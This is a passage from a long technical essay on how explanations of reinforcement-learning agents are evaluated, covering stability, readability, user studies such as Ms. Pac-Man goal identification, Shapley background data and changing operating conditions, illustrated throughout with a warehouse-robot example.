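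Some of this variation may reflect real ambiguity in the run. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the steps that had caused failures in 289 records of language-model agents working together, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts their decision to start by writing code. When the researchers sampled a language model's answer several times, the different answers often matched different experts' views. Different models also disagree. In *ReCast* (2026), three models looked for the root cause of each of 1,496 failed runs, and their valid answers were unanimous for only about half. This is disagreement between explainers rather than instability, but it suggests that many failures have no single obvious cause.

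If an explainer gives a different answer when it is rerun, the new answer may be an error or a second reasonable reading of the same record. One explanation can't show which. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, advise against treating a single run as definitive when testing whether a model's account of itself is faithful, and the same caution makes sense for anyone who reads such an account. In and colleagues rank the steps of a failed run by the share of experts who blamed each one. An explainer could rank steps the same way across its own reruns, listing a step that appears in nine of ten explanations above one that appears in three. The engineer would still have to test both, because a model can repeat the same mistake across runs.

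## Interpretability: can people read the explanation and use it?

An explanation can be faithful and stable yet not help the person who reads it. Researchers assess this by measuring how long the explanation is, how clear or convincing readers find it, or how much it improves readers' performance on a task. Papers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. The sentence "the robot docked because its battery was low" is short and sounds clear, but it misleads anyone who uses it to predict what the robot will do when it is carrying a parcel.

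Papers also disagree on which measures are "subjective" and which are "objective". *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls every measure based on human feedback subjective and keeps "objective" for measures that need no people, such as the agent's rewards. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call a measure objective if it records what people do and subjective if it records their opinions. The discussion below uses their definitions, so a prediction test with right and wrong answers counts as objective.

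### Counting rules and features

Counts are popular because they cost nothing. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed scoring explanations with four numbers, none of which requires a user study:

- *D*, the difference in performance between the agent and the logic given as its explanation;
- *R*, the number of rules in the explanation;
- *F*, the number of features used to build it;
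- *S*, its stability when someone slightly resamples the data.

*R* and *F* are the stand-ins for readability. Rosenfeld turns each into a penalty, which the evaluator subtracts from a performance score:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \cdot \max(0,\ \text{size} - c)$$

The size is the number of rules or features, *c* is the number a reader can take in easily, and λ is the penalty for each one beyond that. With λ = 0.005 and *c* = 1, an explanation with five rules is penalized 0.02. Rosenfeld suggests that *c* might be about 7, based on a famous estimate of how many items people can hold in mind, but leaves both constants to be determined by future user studies.

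The choice of λ can change which explanation gets the better score. Suppose the score is a surrogate's agreement with the warehouse robot at site A, and *c* is 1. The robot's exact policy has three rules, and the surrogate that never docks has two. With any λ above 0.02, the surrogate that never docks gets a better score than the exact policy.

An explanation's size depends on how someone writes it. The robot's policy has three rules as a list, but as a decision tree it has four leaves (end points that name an action) and a depth of three, which is the most questions a reader has to answer. A tree that asks about the battery before the parcel has the same depth and number of leaves as one that asks about the parcel first. But at site A, a reader following the robot step by step answers an average of 1.84 questions with the battery first and 2.2 with the parcel first, because the battery is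 rarely low and the reader can usually stop after the battery question.

*D* is less useful than it seems because it compares only how accurate two models are. In Rosenfeld's example, an opaque cancer detector is right 99.5% of the time and the best readable model 95.5%, so *D* is 0.04. The company can weigh that gain in accuracy against the loss of transparency. Rosenfeld also treats two models as equivalent when *D* is zero, although two detectors with the same accuracy can miss different patients.

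### Short rules over features nobody can name

A count also treats every feature as equally readable. Rosenfeld partly allows for this by counting a constructed feature, such as the maximum length of cancer in a tissue sample, as a single feature as long as the intended user understands it as well as the raw ones. That seems sensible, but it means the count can no longer be calculated without finding out what users understand.

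The surrogates that Qian and Zhao fitted to Ms. Pac-Man agents show that counting the checks in a decision tree can be a badly misleading way to judge whether people can understand it. A neural network first compresses the game's picture into 16 numbers, which the tree uses as features. In one worked example, the reader checks that feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, and arrives at action 7. These three checks are no more than the robot's tree requires. But Qian and Zhao acknowledge that nobody knows what feature 12 measures, so the reader can't tell whether the agent is collecting pellets or running from a ghost.

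*ReShap* also fits a tree to an agent that lands a spacecraft, whose features are physical quantities. One path through that tree fires the main engine if the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, the angular velocity is at most 0.02 and the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. This path is as long as the Ms. Pac-Man one, but it is easy to see that the engine fires to slow the fall. The path also needs only two of its three checks, since the last makes the first redundant.

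Putting the rules into sentences doesn't help if the features have no meaning. *ReShap* has a language model translate each path into prose and instructs it to give a reason in terms of the game. For Ms. Pac-Man, the reason it gives is that feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs, which is accurate but would teach a player nothing.

*ReShap* cuts its printed trees to three levels so that they fit on the page, but computes agreement and return with the full trees. Its good scores therefore don't apply to the trees that people can read.

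### Can people follow the tree?

Qian and Zhao tested their Ms. Pac-Man tree on 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. They gave each participant the tree and the feature values of a game state, and asked which action the tree would choose. Each participant did this four times, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding, but the paper's main text gives no figures for accuracy, response time or trust.

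Even perfect accuracy would only weakly support that conclusion. The correct answer was the tree's action, not the agent's, so a participant could get full marks on a tree that described the agent badly. Participants also only had to compare numbers with thresholds, which people can do without knowing what the numbers mean. The study covered only one tree in one game, so there was no other explanation to compare it with.

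*ReShap* repeats the study with 50 participants and charts their answers, times and trust ratings. The repeat adds little evidence, because the questions don't seem to fit the new tree. All four questions give values, mostly in the thousands, for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features in the older tree's worked example. The tree in *ReShap* splits first on feature 13, for which the questions give no value, and the thresholds in its worked example range from 0.81 to 20.08. The participants were probably reading the old tree, in which case the study doesn't test the surrogate that the paper proposes.

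### Comparing explanations that are equally accurate

Comparing explanations that are all faithful helps show what makes an explanation readable. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares two kinds of faithful explanation for policies that move an agent around a maze. Complete explanations give the agent's action in every state, while contrastive ones give only the differences from a policy the reader already knows. For example, suppose a supervisor is used to an older warehouse robot that turned at obstacles and otherwise drove forward. A contrastive explanation of the new robot is that it does the same, except that it docks when the path is clear, the battery is low and there is no parcel on board.

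People often explain things by comparing them with something the listener already knows, which can save a lot of words. The experiment tested whether this saving makes up for the effort of recalling the known policy. Participants memorised the rule of an imaginary agent called Alice: move up in one half of the maze, move down in the other, and stay put if the way is blocked. They then used a decision tree to predict another agent's move from a marked square. Every leaf named a move in the complete version of the tree, while some leaves in the contrastive version only indicated that the move was the same as Alice's.

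Every tree matched its policy in at least 99% of the sampled test states, so a reader who followed the tree correctly would almost always predict the agent correctly. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten. Narayanan and colleagues generated policies at random and chose ones that covered every combination of tree sizes, including a small complete tree with a large contrastive one, and the reverse. Each participant answered one question for each combination with each type of explanation. Because participants were told to put accuracy before speed, most answers were correct, and the main measures were response time and how difficult people found the question.

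When the two trees were the same size, or the complete one was smaller, the complete tree did better on at least one measure. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, with roughly half as many leaves, the study found no significant difference. A likely reason is that looking up what Alice would do takes about as much effort as the smaller tree saves. Forgetting Alice's rule can't explain the result, since 98% of participants recalled it correctly halfway through.

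This is good evidence that size alone doesn't determine how readable an explanation is, but weaker evidence against contrastive explanations. With about 50 people in the analysis and one question each per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants had also learned Alice's rule only minutes earlier, whereas a supervisor who has worked with the old robot for years wouldn't need to look anything up. The task matters too, since Narayanan and colleagues cite work by Amitai and Amir in which highlighting the differences between two agents did help people choose the better one.

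### Tests of what people do with an explanation

Most papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents involve no users at all. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers they surveyed, and Gyevnar and Towers complain that the studies that do exist mostly ask for opinions. They want researchers to measure what they call actionability, the ability of an explanation to affect or change what people do. The definition needs some care, because a misleading explanation changes behaviour too. Their proposed tests mostly avoid this problem by scoring whether people get something right:

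| What the person has to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action or actions | May be easy to guess, and one action says little about a long run |
| Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Needs several agents, each trained with a different reward |
| Predict the agent's next intermediate goal | Nobody agrees on what counts as an intermediate goal |
| Find a change to the state that alters the action | Checking that a change is the smallest takes a lot of computation |
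| Complete a task together with the agent | People may do well without any explanation |

Response time is easy to record alongside any of these tests, but it is very noisy. Each test is also unsuitable for some explanations. The prediction test can't score an explanation that states the next action, and a counterfactual explanation already contains the answer to the question about changing the state.

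Gyevnar and Towers recommend a baseline condition with no explanation, or one where people learn only the agent's next action. They group the first four tests under debugging, though none of them involves finding a planted fault. Picking out the agent's goal probably comes closest, since pursuing the wrong goal is a common fault.

### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) then ran the goal test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, using four Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward at every step until it lost a life, so it learned to die quickly. The 100 participants, recruited online from the general public, saw a game state with an explanation and picked the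 agent's goal from the four, so guessing would score 25%. They answered four questions for each of four explainers.

The explainers were:

- a video of the agent playing on from a similar situation in its training;
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps;
- a sentence stating the agent's next action;
- a saliency map made with SARFA.

Participants also said how confident they were in each answer and rated each explainer from 1 to 5 on how well it helped them understand the goal and how easy it made the task.

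| Explainer | Correct answers | Understanding | Ease | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 | 60.3% |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 | 35.5% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 | 24.4% |

People felt they understood the goal almost as well from the next action alone as from the video, but they were correct about half as often. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second for accuracy. Ranking the explainers by these ratings would have correctly put the video first but placed the other three in the wrong order.

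Confidence predicted accuracy only for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the saliency map, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers and got 24% of those right, no better than guessing.

Most of the forecast's advantage over guessing came from the agent that tried to die. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign. They identified its goal correctly half the time, while accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%. When the explanation gave only the next action, people did best on the agent that tried to survive, at 46.5%, but that may be because they chose "survive" more than any other goal, whichever agent they were looking at. Towers and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to believe an agent would try to die.

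With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People were drawing the same wrong conclusions rather than guessing at random. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map can reveal a goal only if the network relies on the same objects that people consider important for that goal. This is consistent with Atrey and colleagues' findings on how researchers interpret such maps.

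Showing only the next action is close to the "no explanation" condition that Gyevnar and Towers recommend. Compared with showing only the next action, the saliency map gave no benefit, and only the video was clearly better for all the goals. But the test favours explainers that show what happens later. SARFA was designed to explain a single action and might do better on a test about single actions. No group watched an ordinary clip of the agent, so the video may have helped simply because it showed more of the agent's play. Several participants said the task or the explanations were confusing, and nobody got more than 9 of the 16 questions right.

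Towers and colleagues report that people in other studies were also confident but inaccurate. Septon and colleagues asked participants to choose the better of two agents, and Huber and colleagues asked which rewards an agent valued most. Hong and Roth's volunteers also gained far more confidence than accuracy.

### Should readers' approval count?

Readers normally can't see how the policy reached its decision. They can only compare the explanation with what they would expect a sensible agent to do, so their approval shows only that the explanation is plausible. For an agent that behaves sensibly, a plausible explanation will often be right. But people need explanations most when an agent behaves strangely, as with the Ms. Pac-Man agent that tried to die, and in those cases the plausible explanation is likely to be wrong.

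People may even approve of explanations that have no content. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an agent taught people about Social Security, a subject they knew little about. Some of its explanations were "placebic", meaning they had the form of an explanation but gave no useful information. People reported being satisfied with these too, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with scores on a test of what they had learned. The test was better at identifying explanations that people could act on. If an empty explanation can satisfy readers, their satisfaction is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

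Rosenfeld goes further, arguing that user studies of unfaithful explanations are inherently flawed where law, ethics or safety is at stake. If people like such an explanation, or even perform better with it, the result may reflect confirmation bias, because researchers tend to design studies that confirm what they already believe. Rosenfeld also repeats a dilemma from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. If the explanation follows a different logic from the agent's, it is unclear what the study is evaluating, but if the logic is the same, the explanation could replace the agent.

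The argument holds for whether people approve of an explanation, but it is too strong for how well they perform with it. If an explanation makes people more accurate at predicting the agent's actual behaviour in new states, it must have given them some correct information about the agent, whether or not they liked it. The dilemma also leaves out the common case of an explanation that is partly right. A surrogate that matches the warehouse robot's behaviour except during docking follows a different logic from the robot, but it is still useful to a supervisor who knows about the exception.

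An explanation can be faithful and still be useless to people. A printout of every weight in the agent's network is perfectly faithful to the policy and the same every time, but nobody could use it to predict a single action. Gyevnar and Towers argue that because explanations are for people, researchers have to test them on people. Rosenfeld's counts can't replace such tests, because the unreadable Ms. Pac-Man rules and the readable spacecraft rules would score about the same.

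Gyevnar and Towers would still keep the opinion questions. Ratings indicate whether people are likely to adopt an explainer, and confidence ratings can reveal overconfidence, which accuracy scores alone don't measure. Someone who gets a quarter of the answers right and knows it will probably ask for help, but someone who is sure of the same answers may act on them and end up worse off than with no explanation.

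### What difference expertise makes

Readers need some background to use most of these explanations, and studies differ in how much they require. Qian and Zhao tested only people trained in reinforcement learning, so their study can't show whether a player or an operator could follow the tree. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who couldn't answer the practice questions correctly in two attempts. They reasonably point out that real users would have more training. But about two in five recruits couldn't reliably use small decision trees after a short introduction, even though these trees have a reputation for being easy to read.

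The reward forecast in the Ms. Pac-Man study probably had the same problem. It was the most technical of the four explanations, since readers had to know what a reward is and how an agent learns from it. Towers and colleagues think this may be why people found it so hard. An engineer might have rated it much higher.

It is less clear that expertise makes people more accurate. Towers and colleagues tried to predict each participant's accuracy from their knowledge of AI or the game, age, gender and education. Together these explained 22% of the variation, so they concluded that none of them predicted performance. That conclusion may be premature, because 22% is not negligible, although some of it would arise by chance with only 100 people. The sample came from the general public and may have included few real experts, so the study can't show how engineers would do.

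Whether readers can use an explanation depends on their knowledge of the subject as well as their knowledge of AI. A pathologist already understands the maximum length of cancer in a tissue sample, but a patient might need a paragraph explaining it. The participants in *Beyond Satisfaction* were new to the subject, and the paper suggests that its findings may apply most strongly when an expert agent teaches a beginner. Beginners have little to check an explanation against, so they could plausibly rate an empty one highly, which would make ratings least trustworthy from the readers who depend on explanations most.

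## Context: where, when and for whom the explanation holds

A supervisor reads that a robot docked because its battery was low. This explanation is accurate for that step, and anyone can understand it. But the supervisor can't tell from it whether low batteries are common, whether the robot had other options, what it had been doing before, or what its training rewarded. These facts make up the operating context. When they change, an explanation that was right can become misleading, even though the agent is the same.

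### What the policy leaves out

A policy specifies what to do in every state, including many that the agent will never reach. In a warehouse where the robots charge overnight and never run low, the docking rule is still part of the policy, but it never applies. An explanation that listed all three rules would describe the policy correctly but give a poor idea of what the robots do there.

An explanation also depends on what else the agent could have done. "The robot drove forward" suggests that it could have docked, which is wrong if the dock was out of service. When an airline agent passes a customer to a human, the case may have been too hard for it, or it may have had no tool for issuing refunds. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore ask why an agent took this action now, given the alternatives it had. They consider feature scores for a single step informative only when accompanied by the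 list of possible actions or tools, the parts of the state that shaped the choice, and a way to join the steps into an account of the whole run.

A factory scheduling agent shows how history and goals affect an explanation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that decides which product a German maker of household appliances should produce next. Its reward penalises running short of products the final assembly stations need. It also penalises switching products, because each switch means setting up the machines again. One feature of the state records which product was made last, and having just made product 5 is usually a reason to make more of it. But at one step the stock of product 5 covered the next day's demand while product 8 was running short, and the agent switched. A reader who doesn't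 know about the two penalties would see the same fact count for product 5 at one step and against it at another, and might reasonably conclude that the explainer was broken.

### The same rule at two sites

At site A, the robot docks in 2% of steps, so the surrogate that never docks agrees with it in 98% of steps. At site B, the robot docks in 20% of steps, so agreement drops to 80%, although neither the robot nor the surrogate has changed.

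Reporting agreement separately for each action helps here but doesn't fully solve the problem. A second surrogate turns at obstacles, docks whenever the path is clear and the battery is low, and otherwise drives forward. It ignores the parcel, so it is wrong whenever the robot has a clear path, a low battery and a parcel on board.

| Agreement with the robot | Never docks, site A | Never docks, site B | Ignores parcels, site A | Ignores parcels, site B |
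|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the robot turns | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| When the robot docks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| When the robot drives forward | 100% | 100% | 97% | 67% |
| All steps | 98% | 80% | 98% | 80% |

For the rule that never docks, an engineer can predict the score at site B from site A's figures and the robot's mix of actions at B. Turning makes up 20% of steps and driving forward 60%, and the rule gets all of these right, so the predicted score is 80%. The same calculation gives 98% for the rule that ignores parcels, which is far too high. That rule's mistakes all occur when the robot drives forward with a low battery, and such steps make up a much larger share of forward driving at site B than at site A.

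Splitting the steps by battery level works for both rules, because at either site each rule is right in all full-battery steps and 60% of low-battery steps. But the engineer has to know which fact will differ between the sites, and site A's log has to contain enough low-battery steps to estimate the 60%.

### One docking decision, two sets of scores

Shapley scores depend on the site less obviously, through the background data. The table uses the same docking decision as before, with a clear path, a low battery and no parcel. It shows how much each fact raises the probability of docking, depending on when it becomes known.

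| When the fact becomes known | Weight | Battery, site A | Battery, site B | Parcel, site A | Parcel, site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| After the obstacle fact only | 1/6 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| After the parcel fact only (for the battery) or the battery fact only (for the parcel) | 1/6 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Last | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
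| Score | | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

For example, the battery's score at site B is 0.20/3 + 0.25/6 + 0.40/6 + 0.50/3 = 0.34. The clear path's score is 0.09 at site A and 0.12 at site B.

The parcel's score rises from 0.24 at site A to 0.34 at site B, although the robot is without a parcel equally often at both. At site A, the robot almost certainly won't dock, so learning that it has no parcel hardly matters until the battery is known to be low. At site B, a low battery is likely enough that learning this matters even before the battery level is known.

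If *b* is the share of steps with a low battery, and the other two facts keep their frequencies, the battery's score works out as

$$\phi_{\text{battery}} = 0.683\,(1-b)$$

So at a site where the battery was always low, the battery would score zero, even though the robot would still need a low battery to dock.

### Is the difference a fault?

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how a SHAP explanation can depend on the background data. It imagines a removals firm whose model recommends applicants only if they are both male and good at lifting. The rule treats the two facts alike, yet for an applicant with both, one common form of SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, because 90% of the applicants in the background data are men and only half are good lifters. An auditor could easily miss the discrimination. Drawing every feature value with equal probability gives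 each fact 0.375, but in a realistic model that method can fill the background with odd cases that hide the behaviour people care about.

Their own solution is to treat the scores as a comparison. They prove that, when missing features are filled in from a fixed reference sample, the scores are an average of simpler explanations, each comparing the case with one member of the sample. Changing the sample therefore changes the comparison. On this reading, the scores from sites A and B each explain what set this step apart from the usual steps at that site.

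That seems right, and it means the two sets of scores correctly answer different questions. But a background can still be a poor choice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the average output may not correspond to any real case. For example, the robot's average docking probability at site A is 0.02, but in any actual state it either docks or doesn't. Few supervisors would ask why the robot docked with probability 1 rather than 0.02.

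A reader might ask what would have stopped the robot from docking. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes choosing the background, the set of cases used for comparison, to fit the question. When the reader wants to know what separates this case from nearby cases with a different outcome, it proposes using those cases as the background. For the robot, these are the three states that each differ from the docking state in one fact. Each comparison gives all the credit to the fact that differs, so each of the three facts gets a third of the credit on average.

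| Background data | Battery | No parcel | Clear path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at site A | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Steps at site B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| All eight possible states, equally often | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| The three nearest states without docking | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last two rows would be the same at any site. They are better for someone who wants to know the robot's rule, but worse for someone who wants to know what was special about this step. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes a similar view of marginal and conditional methods, calling each "the right answer to a different question". The marginal method suits questions about the model alone, and the conditional method suits questions about the model and the world that supplies its inputs.

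It is a mistake to use site A's data to answer a question about site B, or to report the scores without naming the background data. Collecting more data from site A won't fix the first mistake. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes this point about the common shortcut of replacing the background data with a few cluster centres. The centres define a slightly different background with its own correct Shapley values, so part of the difference between their scores and those from the full data isn't estimation error.

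Beechey and Şimşek take the background from the states the agent visits under its own policy, so the scores change when the robot moves to site B. Logs from a different agent can therefore give the wrong background, even in the same building. Their proof that a well-trained approximation recovers the exact scores covers only states the agent visits.

### Explanations outside their original conditions

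Conditions other than battery level can also change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies changes by the part of the system they affect and tests them on agents in a small grid. The agents may start from the right-hand side instead of the bottom, stationary obstacles may start moving one square per step, the penalty for hitting an obstacle may shrink from 10 points to 1, or the numbers from which the policy picks its action may be rounded.

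The paper measures how often the agents succeed, but the list is also useful for explanations. New starting points or moving obstacles don't change a fixed policy, but they lead it into different states, as at site B. If only the reward changes and nobody retrains the agent, an explanation of its behaviour still holds, but an explanation of its expected reward may not. Rounding can change which action the agent chooses, so the explainer should treat the result as a new agent until someone has checked it.

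Few studies directly test explanations under changed conditions, and some of the clearest tests use models that aren't agents. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fits a linear surrogate to a neural network trained on California housing data, then compares the two on the tenth of homes with the lowest incomes and the tenth with the highest. The surrogate's fidelity score falls to 0.289 in the low-income group, because the network's behaviour there is far from linear, but remains good in the high-income group, even though the network's fit to the task has changed. A surrogate can therefore stay faithful to a model whose performance is getting worse, so a good fidelity score at a new site is no evidence that the agent works well there.

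*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) finds a similar weakness in proxy models that simplify a network's internal representations. The proxies were less faithful to the original network on programming languages absent from its training data. This could easily go unnoticed if they were tested only on data like the training data.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the two-site example. The researchers trained pairs of agents to carry requested shelves to a delivery point in a simulated warehouse, and used a program to find short logical rules that fit the agents' recorded moves. Under one rule, an agent goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north. The program found the rules from moves in a warehouse of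 11 by 10 squares with 32 shelves, two of them requested at any time. Veronese and colleagues then compared the rules with runs in three harder settings: the same warehouse with one requested shelf, a 20 by 10 warehouse with 80 shelves, and the larger warehouse with one requested shelf.

The match generally got worse, especially in the larger warehouses. It stayed fairly high for loading a shelf, which has one clear purpose, but not for turning, because an agent can often replace one turn with several others. This suggests carrying over the loading rules and distrusting the movement rules, which is more useful than a single verdict on the whole explanation.

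However, their activation rate measures only how often the rules produce an action when the agent took it. It doesn't penalise rules for producing the action when the agent did something else, so a rule that produced "load" in every state would score 100% for loading. The overall rate was also only about 30% in the original warehouse, so there was little faithfulness to lose. It is also unclear from the description whether the runs in the larger warehouses used the agents from the small one or new agents. If they used new agents, the test changed the policy as well as the conditions.

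In a second game, two agents guard a landmark against an opponent. Moving the landmarks closer together or further apart affected the explanation's faithfulness much less, so the rate at which faithfulness fell in the warehouse doesn't apply generally.

Fischer and colleagues also rechecked their explanations in new conditions. Before reading the attributions, they wrote down that the two penalties should lead the agent to make products that are running short and otherwise stay with the current one. They compared these expectations with the attributions from two methods, first on a run with four products and then on another production week with only two. DeepSHAP matched the expectations both times. The other method, which multiplies each input by the gradient, matched them less well in the first run and gave conflicting results in the second week.

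This is a good habit, but the expectations were hard to contradict. If the agent makes a product that is running short, the result supports the first expectation, and if it makes one with plenty of stock, the result can support the second. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the two can conflict. A stricter test would require stating in advance which penalty should outweigh the other in which states. Agreement with an expert's expectations is also closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, since an agent may have learned something the expert didn't expect.

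An engineer can search for unusual states before conditions change. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a method called REACT to find demonstrations of more varied behaviour. For one fully trained agent, REACT's demonstrations covered visibly more of the space than random ones but scored no better on the paper's fidelity measure, at around 0.17. Demonstrations chosen for fidelity alone reached about 0.25. The paper argues that the low score does not reflect the value of seeing how the agent handles extreme cases. This is plausible for someone about to move the agent to a new setting, but establishing it would take a test with users.

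### Keeping a run together with its evidence

For an agent that uses tools, the context is mostly in the execution record. Chaduvula and colleagues propose judging explanations by four criteria of their own:

- scope, meaning whether the explanation covers one step or the whole run;
- grounding, or how well it links to evidence such as tool outputs;
- reliability, which they also call faithfulness;
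- auditability, or how well it supports debugging and replay.

The criteria cover operating context through scope and grounding, but they don't include whether people understand the explanation. Reliability combines properties, and an explanation can have some of them without the others. For the job-advertisement classifiers, the evidence of reliability is stability, meaning that feature rankings stayed similar when the inputs changed slightly.

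They also suggest never giving an explanation alone. Their "Minimal Explanation Packet" holds the explanation, the evidence and circumstances behind it, and the results of reliability checks. For an airline booking, the packet would contain an account of the steps, the customer's request, every tool call and its result, warning flags, and a check of whether the agent behaves consistently when someone replays the run. The design is sensible because it lets a reader see that an agent had no refund tool. However, the reported results cover the flags but not the replays, and nobody tested whether engineers find faults faster with a packet.

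The judge model that set the flags read the 50 airline records without knowing which runs had succeeded. Its state-tracking flag, which appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, was the most informative. Runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%. These four percentages fit only one set of counts:

| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for state tracking | 10 | 6 |
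| Not flagged | 9 | 25 |

That makes 31 successes and 19 failures, but elsewhere the paper reports 28 and 22. If the difference is three runs counted as successes in one place and failures in the other, the gap in success rates is between 27 and 55 percentage points, so its direction stays the same. The size of the gap would be uncertain even without this discrepancy. If the flag had nothing to do with success, a gap as large as the reported one would appear by chance in about 3% of samples like this. The judge model also looked for six kinds of problem, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance.

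The other flags show why no flag should be read as the cause of a failure. Incorrect tool use was flagged in 45% of successful runs but only 32% of failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that this flag picks up minor, recoverable mistakes, perhaps by agents attempting more complicated things.

Chaduvula and colleagues' case against feature attribution is weaker than it looks. They conclude that such methods "cannot be applied reliably to diagnose execution-level failures", but they never applied one to the agent. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no labels, trained a simple model to predict success from those labels, and computed SHAP values for that model. Following the user's intent ranked first, with state tracking and correct tool use close behind. The SHAP values couldn't have located the step where a run went wrong, because the labels don't record individual steps. Chaduvula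 and colleagues themselves say that the values explain the simple model's predictions and not why a particular run failed. A fair comparison would have measured how earlier messages and tool outputs affected one of the agent's later actions.

### What the reader wants it for

The operating context doesn't depend on who reads the explanation, but two people looking at the same step may have different purposes. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) report in *Explainability in Focus* on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where researchers worked out which criteria matter for which use.

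| Purpose | Criteria that matter most | Less important or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging and improving a model | Faithfulness, stability, understanding, knowing where the explanation stops holding, being able to act on it | Users' satisfaction |
| Auditing | Actual understanding, faithfulness, stability, coverage of many cases, the auditor's trust | Joint performance of person and AI, reliance |
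| Daily decisions | Quality of the final decision, relying on the AI only when it is right | Ability to predict the AI |

To test explanations meant for debugging, a study would compare people who improve a model with explanations to people who do so without them. Measuring the model before and after isn't enough, since an expert might have fixed it without the explanations. The three-way split of credit for docking could help an engineer working on the warehouse robot, because the rule might handle any of the three facts wrongly.

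An auditor has to judge the whole system, so explanations of overall behaviour are the most helpful, and single cases serve mainly as signs that something needs a closer look. Coverage matters more for an audit than for a single repair. For example, a folder of explanations from site A might contain nothing about docking. The participants also want auditors to report that they trust the system, but high trust alone can't be a mark of a good explanation, because an auditor who has understood a bad system should trust it less.

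The entry for daily use comes from a worked example rather than a general list. A nurse has to choose which of ten patients gets the one free intensive-care bed. The nurse decides alone, then sees the AI's ranking, with or without an explanation, and decides again. In the proposed experiment the AI is right 80% of the time, so a nurse who always followed it would also be right 80% of the time. An explanation is useful if it helps the nurse reject the AI's wrong advice without also rejecting good advice. Testing whether the nurse could predict the AI's next ranking is optional.

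Experts proposed these lists, but no experiments support them yet, so they probably shouldn't be applied too rigidly. For example, a floor supervisor who decides whether to interrupt a robot is a daily user but does need to predict what it will do. Still, the table shows why different readers can be right to rate the same explanation differently. It also helps with choosing background data. The supervisor at site A wants to know what was unusual there, while the engineer preparing the move wants site B's data, even if the explanation of the robot's rule stays the same.

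### Stating the range

Knowing where an explanation would stop holding is on the seminar's list for debugging, and one can sometimes compute it. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) takes an explanation of one case, *x*<sub>0</sub>, and looks for the largest box around that case in which the explanation stays good enough:

$$\max\ w \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{fidelity}(x) \ge \theta \ \text{ whenever } \ |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le w \ \text{ for every feature } i$$

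The user sets the required fidelity θ, and *w* is how far each feature may move. A box contains infinitely many points and the tester can query the model only a limited number of times, so the method certifies the box with high probability rather than certainty. The box describes a range of inputs but doesn't show how often the agent will be inside it, which depends on the site.

A useful statement of where an explanation holds gives the conditions in which someone checked it, how common those conditions were, the version of the agent, and the actions or tools the agent had. Reports of Shapley scores should also name the background data, and an account of a single run should come with the execution record. A date is worth adding because, as Fischer and colleagues point out, the assumptions behind an explanation stop holding as conditions change, so someone has to repeat the checks regularly.

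The note for the surrogate that never docks could be short. It would include the rule's origin at site A, where the battery was low in 5% of steps, and its record there. The rule matched the robot in every step with a full battery and in 60% of those with a low one, missing every docking. The note would also include the fact that nobody has tried the rule with the charging dock out of service. If a manager at site B knows that batteries there are low half the time, and that obstacles and parcels are as common as at site A, the manager could work out before anyone moves the robot that the rule will match it in about 80% of steps.

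## When the criteria conflict and when they do not

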